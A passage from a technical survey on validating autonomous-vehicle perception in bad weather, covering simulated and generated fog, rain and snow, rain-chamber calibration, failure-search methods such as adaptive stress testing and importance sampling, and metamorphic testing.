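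The good result in fog is limited evidence, because the model draws its errors afresh at each step and the paper describes nothing that would make a miss last. If fog gives the van's detector a 50 per cent chance of missing a pedestrian in any frame, and the misses are independent, the chance of nine in a row from a given frame is about 0.2 per cent. But if the detector misses a pedestrian because of a grey coat against a grey wall, it will probably go on missing them until the van is closer. Software that smooths out brief gaps can therefore pass a test with independent misses and still fail when misses persist. Fei and colleagues also leave calibration against real sensor data to future work, so their claim that the model's errors make simulation match physical behaviour better is still untested.

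Other teams learn the errors from data. Fei and colleagues describe an earlier method, the Perception Error Model, that compares a real system's output with the true positions of objects and reproduces the differences. It relates errors to properties such as distance and orientation, so it would need separate data for fog. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a model to generate sequences of sensor noise that lead to collisions at a junction. The sequences can include lasting errors, but the training selects for collisions and isn't tied to any kind of weather.

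A cruder method is often enough to find out what the rest of the vehicle needs from its sensors. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, cut off a simulated lidar's view beyond a set distance in a scenario with speeds up to 80 km/h. There were no collisions with a range of 45 metres or more. At 30 metres the collision rate was 66 per cent, and at 20 metres every run ended in a collision. They also added random false points, which caused hazardous behaviour every time at densities of 0.75 per cent or more, but collisions only at 5.97 per cent.

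Tests like these use the simulator to find how far away the vehicle must be able to detect things. A separate test is needed to find which fog conditions reduce its detection range to that distance. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add that a simulated weather condition must affect all the sensors at once and at the same level of detail, or the results will be inaccurate.

### From translated images to generated video

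Generative models offer a third way to produce bad weather, by learning its appearance from examples. DeepRoad (2018), an early case, trained a network to translate sunny road images into bad-weather ones using a separate collection of each, so it didn't need photographs of the same street in both conditions. It then compared a steering model's output on each original image and its translation. Because the road was the same, a large change in the steering angle counted as an error.

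In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) object that DeepRoad needs a collection of images for every new condition and tests single images rather than driving. They used pretrained diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt and, for editing, by the original picture. The team placed these models between a conventional simulator, which still handled the physics, and the driving software, which received the altered images. Diffusion took roughly one to two seconds per image, too slow for driving, so the team trained a faster network for each condition to imitate the results in 12 milliseconds.

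Four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times in these altered surroundings, compared with 31 times in the simulator's own conditions. But 411 of the 600 failures came from one of the three editing methods, which redraws the whole image and produced the images people rated least realistic. Some of these 411 may be reactions to images that no camera would record. The team ruled out rain and snow because they change the tyres' grip. The nine conditions it chose for driving included a dust storm and night but not fog.

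In CARLA, the same method exposed 25 red-light violations and three collisions by InterFuser, a system with three cameras and a lidar. InterFuser had no violations or collisions in the ordinary simulation. The software altered only the camera images, so in the dust storm the lidar still worked as if the air were clear and helped InterFuser more than it would in a real storm.

World models generate video by predicting how a scene develops, and some respond to the vehicle's steering and braking. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. It produces camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, time of day or road layout, partly by typing a description. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a snow-covered tropical street and a flooded cul-de-sac. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam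 video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

This is useful for conditions that a fleet rarely or never meets, but the announcement includes no measurements of how closely the generated snow or fog matches what sensors record in real snow or fog. The lidar data need the closest check, because Waymo produced them by adapting a model trained on ordinary video, which does not contain laser echoes. The underlying technology has since advanced, and users of Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* can change the weather with text instructions while the simulation is running.

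Consistency is easier to demonstrate. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows a snow-covered road at night from seven camera views, and the snow and traffic stay consistent throughout the sequence. On a general video benchmark, the model scored 96.2 for keeping the subject of a driving scene consistent, against 90.4 for a comparison model. A closed-loop test needs this consistency, but consistent snow can still differ from real snow in ways that affect a detector.

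Severity is also hard to control in generated video. *muSync-GS* (2026) describes tests that prompted three video generators for "very heavy rain at 50 millimeters per hour". The rain simulators in the previous section calculate the number of drops from such a figure. A video generator relies on what it learned to associate with the words, and few videos come with a rain gauge reading. The van's testers could use generated video to look for new kinds of failure, but not to find the rain rate at which the detector fails.

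### When the generator removes the pedestrian

Suppose testers convert a clear video of a pedestrian into a foggy one and the detector reports nobody. The fog may have hidden the pedestrian, or the generator may have erased them, in which case the detector is right and the label is wrong. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses "hallucination" for this kind of output, which looks plausible but no longer matches reality.

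*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that converts driving videos between clear weather and fog, rain or snow. Videos of the same drive in two kinds of weather hardly exist, so the team took real bad-weather videos, generated an approximate clear version of each, and trained the model to recreate the real video from the clear version. The model learned details that hand-written rules usually omit, such as splashes from tyres and the effect of wipers. With this training alone, it could still invent objects and alter road structures.

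To reduce them, Ning and colleagues ran a segmentation model on the input and the output to outline lane lines, pedestrians and vehicles. They rewarded the generator when the two sets of outlines overlapped. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the total area the two sets cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Further training raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69.

That is a real improvement, but very different results can produce an average of 0.69. Every outline may have shifted a little, or 31 clips in 100 may have lost their pedestrians while the other 69 kept them perfectly, which would be much worse for the van's testers. Fog can legitimately make a pedestrian harder to outline, so comparing outlines between clear and bad weather is unreliable. For this reason, the team also calculated the reward without a weather prompt, when the model tends to leave the weather as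 it was. The check is therefore less reliable when the generator adds fog, although the testers need it more for those clips.

Baresi and colleagues similarly compared the outline of the road before and after editing, and rejected any image that scored below 0.9. This removed about 48 per cent of the images from the method that redraws everything, but less than 1 per cent from a method that copies the road's pixels unchanged. People then judged 108 pairs of images and agreed on 87. The automatic check had accepted three bad images among these, which the paper reports as 3 per cent of the 87. But only 23 of the 87 were bad, so the check missed 13 per cent of the bad images.

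Checking outlines also misses changes in colour. In CARLA the team checked the outlines of traffic lights as well, but a red light that had faded or turned green would keep its shape and pass the check. Since 25 of the 28 new failures there were red-light violations, someone should look at those frames before attributing the violations to InterFuser.

Copying the important pixels from the clear picture into the foggy one prevents a pedestrian from disappearing. But the copied pixels have no fog in front of them, so the detector gets a sharp figure against a pale background. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) instead ties the generated video to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street, which limits drift and invented detail while still letting the pixels change.

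For fog, the van's testers can also use the equation from the previous section to calculate how much contrast a pedestrian should keep at the clip's visibility. If the pedestrian should still have plenty of contrast but the clip shows no trace of them, the generator has removed them and the testers should discard the clip.

### Rain from nozzles

A rain chamber sprays real water on a physical sensor. Testers can park a van under the nozzles with its wipers running, and its camera will record the drops on the windscreen, so no one has to model how they bend light. Jtown in Japan offers rain at 30, 50 and 80 millimetres per hour, and CARISSMA in Germany reaches about 104. The PAVIN platform in France, run by the public agency Cerema, produces both rain and fog.

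However, the rate shown on the control panel is often wrong. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the European ROADVIEW project at two of these sites.

| Site | Set rate (mm/h) | Measured rate (mm/h) | Measured as a share of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | 87% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | 70% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | 62% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | 112% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | 82% |
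| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | 79% |

A detector that passed at a nominal 50 mm/h of rain in CARISSMA actually passed at about 31 mm/h. The percentage error varies, so testers can't correct for it with a single factor.

Even the measured rain rate does not fully determine what a lidar records. Xia and colleagues describe a study by Montalban and colleagues that used artificial rain from 20 to 120 mm/h. The number of lidar points on the target fell at medium and high rates, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. Montalban and colleagues attributed this to the use of different nozzles between settings, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. In another study, by Choe and colleagues, the echoes grew weaker between 20 and 40 mm/h, but the number of points hardly depended on the rain. Testers who assume that more rain is always harder for the sensor could test only the top setting and miss a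 worse result at a lower one.

Xia and colleagues, most of them at Tongji University in Shanghai, wanted to describe artificial rain in terms of the real rain it most resembles. They used a single-lane facility with overhead nozzles, set to "drizzle". They measured the rain at 45 points under one group of three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The points formed five rows of nine along the lane. At each point, a laser instrument counted the drops and sorted them by size and falling speed, with 32 classes for each.

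The comparison data were more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou with the same kind of instrument. For each point in the chamber, the software selected natural samples with nearly the same rain rate and averaged their grids. It then calculated a realism score of at most 1 from the similarity between this average and the chamber's grid, with deductions for combinations of drop size and speed that the natural rain did not contain.

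A sensor looking down the lane looks through a line of such points, so the team calculated one equivalent rate for each line, or path. If point *i* has rain rate *Rᵢ* and realism score *wᵢ*, the equivalent rate and its basic uncertainty are

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

Here *σ*² is the weighted variance of the rain rate along the path, and *n*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of points on the path, adjusted for their unequal weights. Points with realistic drops get more weight. The team then widened the uncertainty if the drops on the path were unrealistic overall, or if lidar results fell outside their range in real rain. To check the lidar results, they aimed a lidar at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the number and strength of the lidar points on the dummy with those in RainSense, a set of 728 recordings made in natural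 rain with the same type of lidar and dummy.

| Path | Average rate (mm/h) | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.96 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.84 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.18 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.31 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.41 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.86 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

All six paths were in the same lane at the same setting, yet Path II got about two and a half times as much rain as Path V. Even on Path V, the rain was far heavier than what meteorologists call drizzle. The artificial rain also had too many small, slow drops, possibly because the nozzles broke the water up too finely. The drops were least realistic on the wettest paths, II and III. They were most realistic on Path V, but the lidar recorded far more points on the dummy there than it did in natural rain.

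Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI as the best compromise. The same two paths come out best on the usual measures of how evenly rain falls along a path, so the new method did not change the choice in this case. However, testers can use it to see what is wrong with the other four paths and to get a rain rate they can compare with a weather record. The evidence for Path VI is weaker than the table suggests, because the team estimated its rain from Paths IV and V, which lie on either side of it.

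The narrow uncertainty bands also need careful interpretation. The ±0.31 for Path IV is the uncertainty in the equivalent rate. The rain varies much more along that path, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. The band also doesn't cover the whole distance to the dummy, because the lidar beam passed through 20 metres of rain and the team measured only 7.2 metres of it. The rest may be similar if the nozzles repeat the same pattern, but that would need checking.

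The study covers one setting in one facility and compares only lidar results with natural rain. The van has only a camera, so its testers would have to repeat the comparison using measures such as contrast or the detector's confidence, which Xia and colleagues suggest but did not try. The testers would also need data from heavier natural rain, because both reference collections stop at 20 mm/h. That is below the lowest rate at Jtown, so the method can't yet give an equivalent for the 50 mm/h in the van's test plan.

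## Searching simulated conditions for failures

The van's testers can now simulate far more conditions than they can test the detector in. Which ones they should choose depends on whether they want to know how often the detector will fail in the town's weather or which permitted condition is worst for it.

### How often and how badly

Suppose each test produces a margin *m(c)*, the detector's confidence in the pedestrian under condition *c* minus the cut-off score. A negative margin is a failure. If *p(c)* is the probability of condition *c* in the town, the failure rate is

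$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{m(c)<0\}\bigr]=\int_C \mathbf{1}\{m(c)<0\}\,p(c)\,dc,$$

where **1**{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The worst permitted condition is

$$c^{*}=\arg\min_{c\in C}\,m(c).$$

The second formula does not contain *p*, so its result does not depend on how often *c\** occurs. Suppose detector A falls 0.4 below the cut-off, but only in a mix of dense fog and low sun that the town gets for one hour in ten years. Detector B falls below the cut-off on most foggy mornings, but never by more than 0.05. B will miss far more people, even though A has the worse worst case.

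*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) adds a task that lies between the two, finding the most likely failure:

$$\arg\max_{c\in C}\,p(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(c)<0.$$

For the van, this might be a failure in drizzle at dusk with a wet windscreen, which an engineer would probably want to fix before a failure in the worst blizzard. The survey uses "falsification" to mean finding any failure. Many searches meant to find the worst case are falsification in this sense, because they stop at the first negative margin.

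### Grids and random draws

A grid tests every combination of a few chosen levels of each factor and needs only the detector's final output. The number of runs grows quickly with each new factor, and the grid leaves gaps between the levels. A grid of 1,024 runs with four levels per factor includes only four visibilities, whereas 1,024 random draws include about 1,024.

If testers draw conditions from *p*, the share of runs that fail directly estimates the failure rate. But finding rare failures this way takes many runs. If one draw in 1,000 leads to a failure, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. So 3,000 runs without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

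Random points also tend to clump. A Halton sequence avoids this by filling gaps between earlier points. For a single factor, the points fall 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8 of the way along the range, and so on, so coverage is fairly even whenever the testers stop.

### A taxiing aircraft confused by its own shadow

Random draws were enough to expose serious faults in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's sideways offset and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller steers. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the system in closed loop, using a flight simulator and VerifAI, a toolkit for searching simulated conditions. The Boeing members of the team did not tell the testers at Berkeley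 which images they had trained the network on, so the testers could not deliberately target conditions missing from those images.

The software chose the time of day uniformly at random between 6 am and 6 pm. Two-thirds of the runs were dry, with any of six cloud types. The rest had rain at 25 to 100 per cent of the simulator's maximum, and only cloud types that can produce rain. The plane started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, it had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

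The plane passed 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. These figures do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail at a real airport, where it may be rainy less than a third of the time and planes seldom start 8 metres from the centreline.

To find the causes, the team plotted each run's margin of success or failure against each setting. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. The plane also veered off the runway if it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. At 8 am the plane did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky.

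The images suggested that the plane's own shadow was the cause. It enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. The team then ran two sets of cloudless tests that varied only the time of day, one with the simulator's shadows on and one with them off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two sets. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the plane passed every test it had previously failed, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller.

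Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on random draws removed the dependence on cloud and time of day but did not fix the problem at the crossing. After retraining with extra images from the crossing, the plane rarely left the runway, but it still typically strayed several metres. This version also did worse elsewhere than the other retrained versions.

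The team also tried a more directed search, the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of conditions, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, makes similar conditions more likely in the next batch, and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on the network retrained with random draws, the method had found the crossing by itself, putting 79 per cent of its probability on the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres.

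Training on the failures it found did not raise the pass rate, though. Adding 20 per cent more ordinary random images to the training set raised the rate from 82 to 85 per cent. Adding the same number of images from the cross-entropy search left it at 82 per cent, and adding images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73 per cent. The van's testers should therefore rerun the whole test plan after retraining on failures, including the conditions that the detector handled before.

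### Following the gradient

If the testers have the detector's parameters, they can calculate which small change in the weather would lower the margin fastest. The fog equation is a simple example. When the attenuation coefficient *β* rises slightly, the brightness of a pixel at distance *d* changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial\beta}=d\,t\,(A-J).$$

For the dark coat 20 metres away in fog with 50 metres' visibility, adding 0.001 to *β* brightens the coat by about 1.1 on the scale from 0 to 255. Working backwards through the detector's calculations gives the effect of each pixel on the margin. The effect of the fog is then the sum over all pixels:

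$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial\beta}=\sum_x\frac{\partial m}{\partial I(x)}\,\frac{\partial I(x)}{\partial\beta}.$$

In projected gradient descent, the software moves *β* a little in the direction that lowers *m*, brings it back if it has left the permitted range, and repeats. This has little advantage for a single setting, because the testers could just try 20 fog densities. It is more useful with thousands of settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, because one backward pass computes all the slopes at once. The method requires the model's parameters and a simulator in which every step has a usable slope. Ordinary driving simulators don't meet the second requirement.

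*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) was an early example of using gradients to search simulated weather for failures. It started from fog and snow like those in ImageNet-C and let the search choose values that would normally be random. These were the numbers used to generate the fog's cloudy pattern and the intensities of individual snowflakes.

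In a sample of 1,000 photographs, ResNet-50, a classifier design from 2015, correctly classified 75.2 per cent of the clear pictures. Random snow lowered its accuracy only to 74.8 per cent, but optimised snow lowered it to 3.1 per cent. DINOv2, a much stronger model from 2023, fell from 86.1 per cent on clear pictures to 14.2 per cent in the benchmark's main snow test. People could name the object in 90 per cent of the optimised snow pictures, compared with 95.4 per cent of the clear ones.

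Most of this effect comes from using the gradient. Across eight corruptions, only one of which was weather, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1 per cent, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2 per cent in at most 100 steps.

The fog results come from an earlier version of the paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Its scores use a scale where 100 roughly matches the best accuracy achieved by training on the optimised attack itself. ResNet-50 scored 15.8 against fog and 11.9 against snow. Training it on random mixtures of simple image alterations raised the scores to 28.6 and 24.7. Optimised snow looked lighter than the random snow it replaced, so the amount of snow in a picture is a poor guide to how hard the picture is for a classifier.

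### Snow that moves through the scene

*Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) tested optical flow models, which estimate how each part of a scene has moved between two video frames. Its simulated particles were more physically realistic than flat snow added to a single photograph. The software placed about 3,000 particles in the three-dimensional scene, hid those behind objects, made near ones larger and moved them consistently from one frame to the next.

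The search could shift each particle's position and change its colour and transparency. A penalty discouraged large shifts, but it was weaker for distant particles because their movement is less visible. The goal was to make the model estimate zero motion. The team measured the damage as the average difference, in pixels, between the model's motion estimates on the altered frames and on the clear ones.

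| Model | Random snow | Optimised snow |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 |

Optimisation roughly doubled the damage to the two better models. The effect was much greater for the flat snow, where random flakes did almost no harm and optimised ones ruined the classifier's performance. The physical limits can't explain all of this difference, because the tasks and measures also differ.

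RAFT's error was 3.50 pixels in random rain and 9.53 in optimised rain, but the team measured random rain on the full set of frame pairs and optimised rain on only 115 pairs. For fog, the error fell from 3.59 to 0.92 pixels with the same change of frames, so the rain figures are not a reliable measure of how much the optimisation added to the error.

Adding random snow to half of RAFT's training frames from one dataset helped against optimised snow too, cutting the damage from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels. Accuracy on clear frames also improved slightly. The damage from random fog hardly changed (3.54 and 3.52), so the van's makers can't count on snow training to help in fog. Optimising snow for one test set can take several days on a powerful graphics processor.

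### Searching without the model's parameters

A company that buys its detector from a supplier may see only the detector's boxes and confidence scores. It can still search for conditions that cause failures if each run gives a graded score. A result of only "detected" or "missed" doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a failure.

Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are slow or expensive. The software fits a smooth statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the margin *μ(c)*, with uncertainty *σ(c)*, for every untested condition. A common rule is to test the condition with the lowest *μ(c)* − 2*σ(c)* next. Suppose the prediction is 0.10 ± 0.02 for fog at 80 metres' visibility and 0.15 ± 0.10 for low sun on a wet windscreen. The rule gives 0.06 for the fog and −0.05 for the sun, so the software tests the sun next, although the fog has the lower predicted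 margin. The method works well with a handful of settings but becomes unreliable with hundreds.

Evolutionary methods keep a group of candidate conditions, and change and recombine the ones that harm the model's performance most. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a closely related method, particle swarm optimisation, to place a triangular shadow on a road sign. Each candidate consisted of six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. At every step, each candidate moved towards its own best position so far and the best position so far in the whole group. The team based the shadow's darkness on real photographs, in which shaded areas had on average 43 per cent of the lightness value of unshaded ones.

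The search found a shadow that changed the classifier's output for 98.23 per cent of the US signs and 90.47 per cent of the German ones. Successful searches took an average of 91 queries to the classifier for the US signs and 127 for the German ones. Outdoors, the team used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25 mph sign and filmed the sign while approaching it. The classifier got all 220 frames wrong and labelled 95.91 per cent of them "35". A person had marked the sign's position in each frame, so the test did not include a detector.

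A simulation of the moving sun is more relevant to weather testing. In it, the model misclassified a German 30 km/h sign only between 8:28:07 and 8:30:52 a.m. The shadow of a fixed object could therefore cause the same error for under three minutes on every sunny day of the season, and a tester who visited at nine o'clock would miss it. Training on random shadows reduced the search's success rate to about 59 per cent on US signs and 74 per cent on German ones, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.1 percentage points.

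Later work has moved from road signs to lane detection. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes how bright patches inside a shadow can pass for lane markings. In its tests, patches shaped by a genetic algorithm caused a real car with a commercial driver-assistance device to leave its lane. In a study with human participants, 83.6 per cent did not notice the patterns. Sunlight through a fence also puts bright stripes on a shaded road, without any attacker, so the van's testers should include some.

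Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, searched for simulated rain that misleads models trained to match pictures with text. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts its centre, width and tilt after each batch. The settings they searched included the density, length, width and direction of the streaks, and patches of brighter and darker light. Accuracy on 300 photographs fell from 93–98 per cent to 35–58 per cent, depending on the model.

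Hu and colleagues call the rain physically plausible, but their limits mostly restrict how far the result can differ from the original picture. In the first stage, the rain layer can make up to 70 per cent of the mix, which leaves the photograph with 30 per cent of its contrast. The streaks and the light don't vary with distance, and no setting corresponds to millimetres of rain per hour. The result shows that these models have a weakness, but the van's testers can't use it to work out how heavy the rain must be for the weakness to appear.

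*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) extends evolutionary search to closed-loop driving. It describes each test by a road, a type of image change and an intensity from 1 to 5, with 5 set just below the point where a person could no longer make out the scene. Evolutionary search works best if neighbouring values have similar effects, but types of image change such as "fog" and "blur" have no natural order. The team therefore ran 49 image changes at five intensities on ten roads, 2,450 scenarios in all, and ranked the changes by how often they made one lane-keeping model fail. The ranking places changes with similar failure rates next to each other, but it may mislead a search on a different model.

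### The most likely route to a failure

During a drive the weather changes from moment to moment, so a closed-loop test involves a sequence of conditions. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated on an aircraft collision avoidance system, looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. If each condition depends only on the one before, the log-probability of a sequence is

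$$\log p(c_1,\dots,c_T)=\log p(c_1)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log p(c_t\mid c_{t-1}).$$

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a high reward. A typical reward adds up these log-probabilities and subtracts a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

Suppose the van hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses them in nine consecutive frames. Nine independent glitches, each with a probability of 0.1, have a combined probability of one in a billion. If a drop has a probability of 0.001 of landing in front of the pedestrian and 0.9 of staying put in each of the next eight frames, the probability that it hides them in all nine is about 0.00043. Adaptive stress testing would favour the drop, which is also the failure the engineers are more likely to meet.

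Adaptive stress testing treats the driving software as a black box, but it needs some control over the simulator. In one of Lee's versions, controlling the random number generator is enough. The search tries different random seeds at each step and builds a tree of the most promising sequences. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree with a deep neural network and found failures that were more likely to occur, using less computation. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. The van's testers could use it to compare an update with the software it replaces.

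The main weakness of such searches is that they tend to settle on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. Testers who fixed the drop problem would still not know about the next one. Later versions, described in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), add a reward for sequences unlike those already found.

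| Method | Access to the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or random draws | Final output | Real frequencies, if the aim is a failure rate |
| Gradient search | All parameters | A simulator with usable slopes |
| Bayesian or evolutionary search | A graded score | Settings with a meaningful order |
| Adaptive stress testing | Outcome of each run, ideally with a distance to failure | Control of the simulator's random events, and their probabilities |

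### Estimating a rare failure rate

None of these searches gives a failure rate by itself, because they deliberately run bad conditions too often. Plain random sampling does give one, but it can take a huge number of runs. With *N* runs, the standard error as a share of the true rate is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-P_{\text{fail}}}{N\,P_{\text{fail}}}}.$$

To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10 per cent (one standard error), testers need about a million runs, which will contain about 100 failures. If each run takes 30 seconds, as in the taxiing study, a million runs take 347 days on one computer.

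Importance sampling can reduce this greatly. The testers draw conditions from a different distribution *q*, in which dangerous weather is common, and give each failure a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{m(c_i)<0\}\,\frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)}.$$

Suppose dense fog fills one hour in 1,000, and the detector fails in 10 per cent of runs in dense fog and in no others. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. The testers simulate dense fog in half of their runs, 500 times its natural share, so they weight each failure by 1/500, or 0.002. About 1,900 of these runs estimate the failure rate as precisely as a million runs with fog at its natural frequency. They contain about 95 failures, which gives an estimate of 95 × 0.002 / 1,900, or 1 in 10,000.

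The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detector also fails once in 100,000 runs in clear air. The 950 clear runs will almost certainly miss this, and the estimate will be about 10 per cent too low, with no sign of the error in the results. If one such failure does occur, its weight of about 2 will raise the estimate more than tenfold. Testers should therefore leave a reasonable share of *q* on ordinary weather and be suspicious of an estimate that depends on one or two heavily weighted failures.

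The best sampling distribution *q* would draw only failing conditions, in proportion to their real frequency, but finding it would require already knowing the failure rate. Testers can instead approximate it in steps with the cross-entropy method. Estimating the failure rate also finds individual failures, and the most likely one is then easy to identify, according to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023).

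The estimate is only as accurate as *p*. In the fog example, doubling the frequency of dense fog in *p* doubles the estimated failure rate. If the company expands to a foggier town, the testers can reuse the same runs by replacing *p* with that town's frequencies, as long as *q* covered the town's weather.

### Weather that never occurs

A serious objection to optimised weather is that it may never occur in reality. The flat snow search could set every flake separately. If an error requires each of just 100 flakes to have a brightness in a particular half of its range, random snowfall will produce it about once in 10³⁰ pictures. The optimised flakes are also partly specific to the model used in the search. Snow that cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.1 per cent left a different classifier, ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, with an accuracy of 65.2 per cent, compared with its 81.4 per cent in random snow.

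Choosing a model by its results in optimised weather can lead to the wrong choice. Kaufmann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist small pixel changes. Averaged over their eight corruptions, the specially trained model scored higher when the corruptions were optimised (13.9 per cent against 1.6 per cent) but lower when they were not (43.2 per cent against 55.2 per cent). It also did worse on ImageNet-C. The ordinary model would therefore be the better choice for a company whose vans drive through ordinary snow.

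Schmalfuss and colleagues accept that nobody can manipulate the weather, and defend their method as a test of worst-case conditions. This defence is reasonable for searching over snowfall rates or sun angles, but weak for searching over the position of each flake. A van can spend an hour in fog of the same density, but the arrangement of snowflakes changes with every frame.

The testers can build this difference into the search. Let *c* stand for the conditions that persist, such as visibility, snowfall rate and the sun's height, and *z* for the details that chance settles, such as where the flakes are. The search then looks for the persistent condition with the highest failure rate over random details:

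$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c\in C}\;P_{z\sim p(z\mid c)}\bigl[m(c,z)<0\bigr].$$

Zhong and colleagues did something similar to prepare their outdoor test, averaging each shadow's effect over the original picture and ten randomly altered copies.

Physical constraints on *c* also help. The taxiing study allowed rain only from clouds that can produce it, and the simulator moved the plane's shadow with the sun, so the search could not pair a sun position with the wrong shadow. The van's testers can also exclude combinations that fall below some frequency in joint weather records, although if the records are short, this will exclude some weather that does occur. These constraints do not correct errors in the simulator, which a search for failures is also quite good at finding.

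An easy check is to rerun a failure with new random details. If the search finds a miss at a certain snowfall rate, the testers can simulate 200 new snowfalls at that rate. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 60 of them, the van has a problem with snow. If it misses the pedestrian in none, the search probably found an unlucky arrangement of flakes that the van will never encounter.

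## Scoring failures and finding where a model breaks down

To count misses in 200 simulated snowfalls, the van's testers have to know whether each scene contains a pedestrian. They already know this in a driving simulator, but with edited photographs they usually reuse the labels from the clear picture. If someone marked a pedestrian in that picture, the detector should still find that pedestrian after the software adds snow. This saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes that the snow hasn't changed the correct label.

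### Reusing the clear picture's answer

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs, which is useful when nobody knows what each output should be. For example, a tester can check that a program gives sin(−0.3) = −sin(0.3) without knowing either value. *DeepRoad*, the image-translation study described earlier, writes the general rule as

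$$p(f_I(i))=f_O(p(i)),$$

where *p* is the program, *i* is the input, *f<sub>I</sub>* is the change to the input and *f<sub>O</sub>* is the change the tester expects in the output. In most weather tests, *f<sub>O</sub>* leaves the output as it was.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this rule to three models that predict a steering angle from camera images. They added fog and rain with Photoshop effects and assumed that the correct angle would stay the same. Since a car can safely follow slightly different lines, they allowed some error and counted a failure only if

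$$(\hat\theta-\theta_t)^2>\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

Here *θ̂* is the labelled angle, *θ<sub>t</sub>* is the model's angle on the altered image, and MSE<sub>orig</sub> is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses *λ*.

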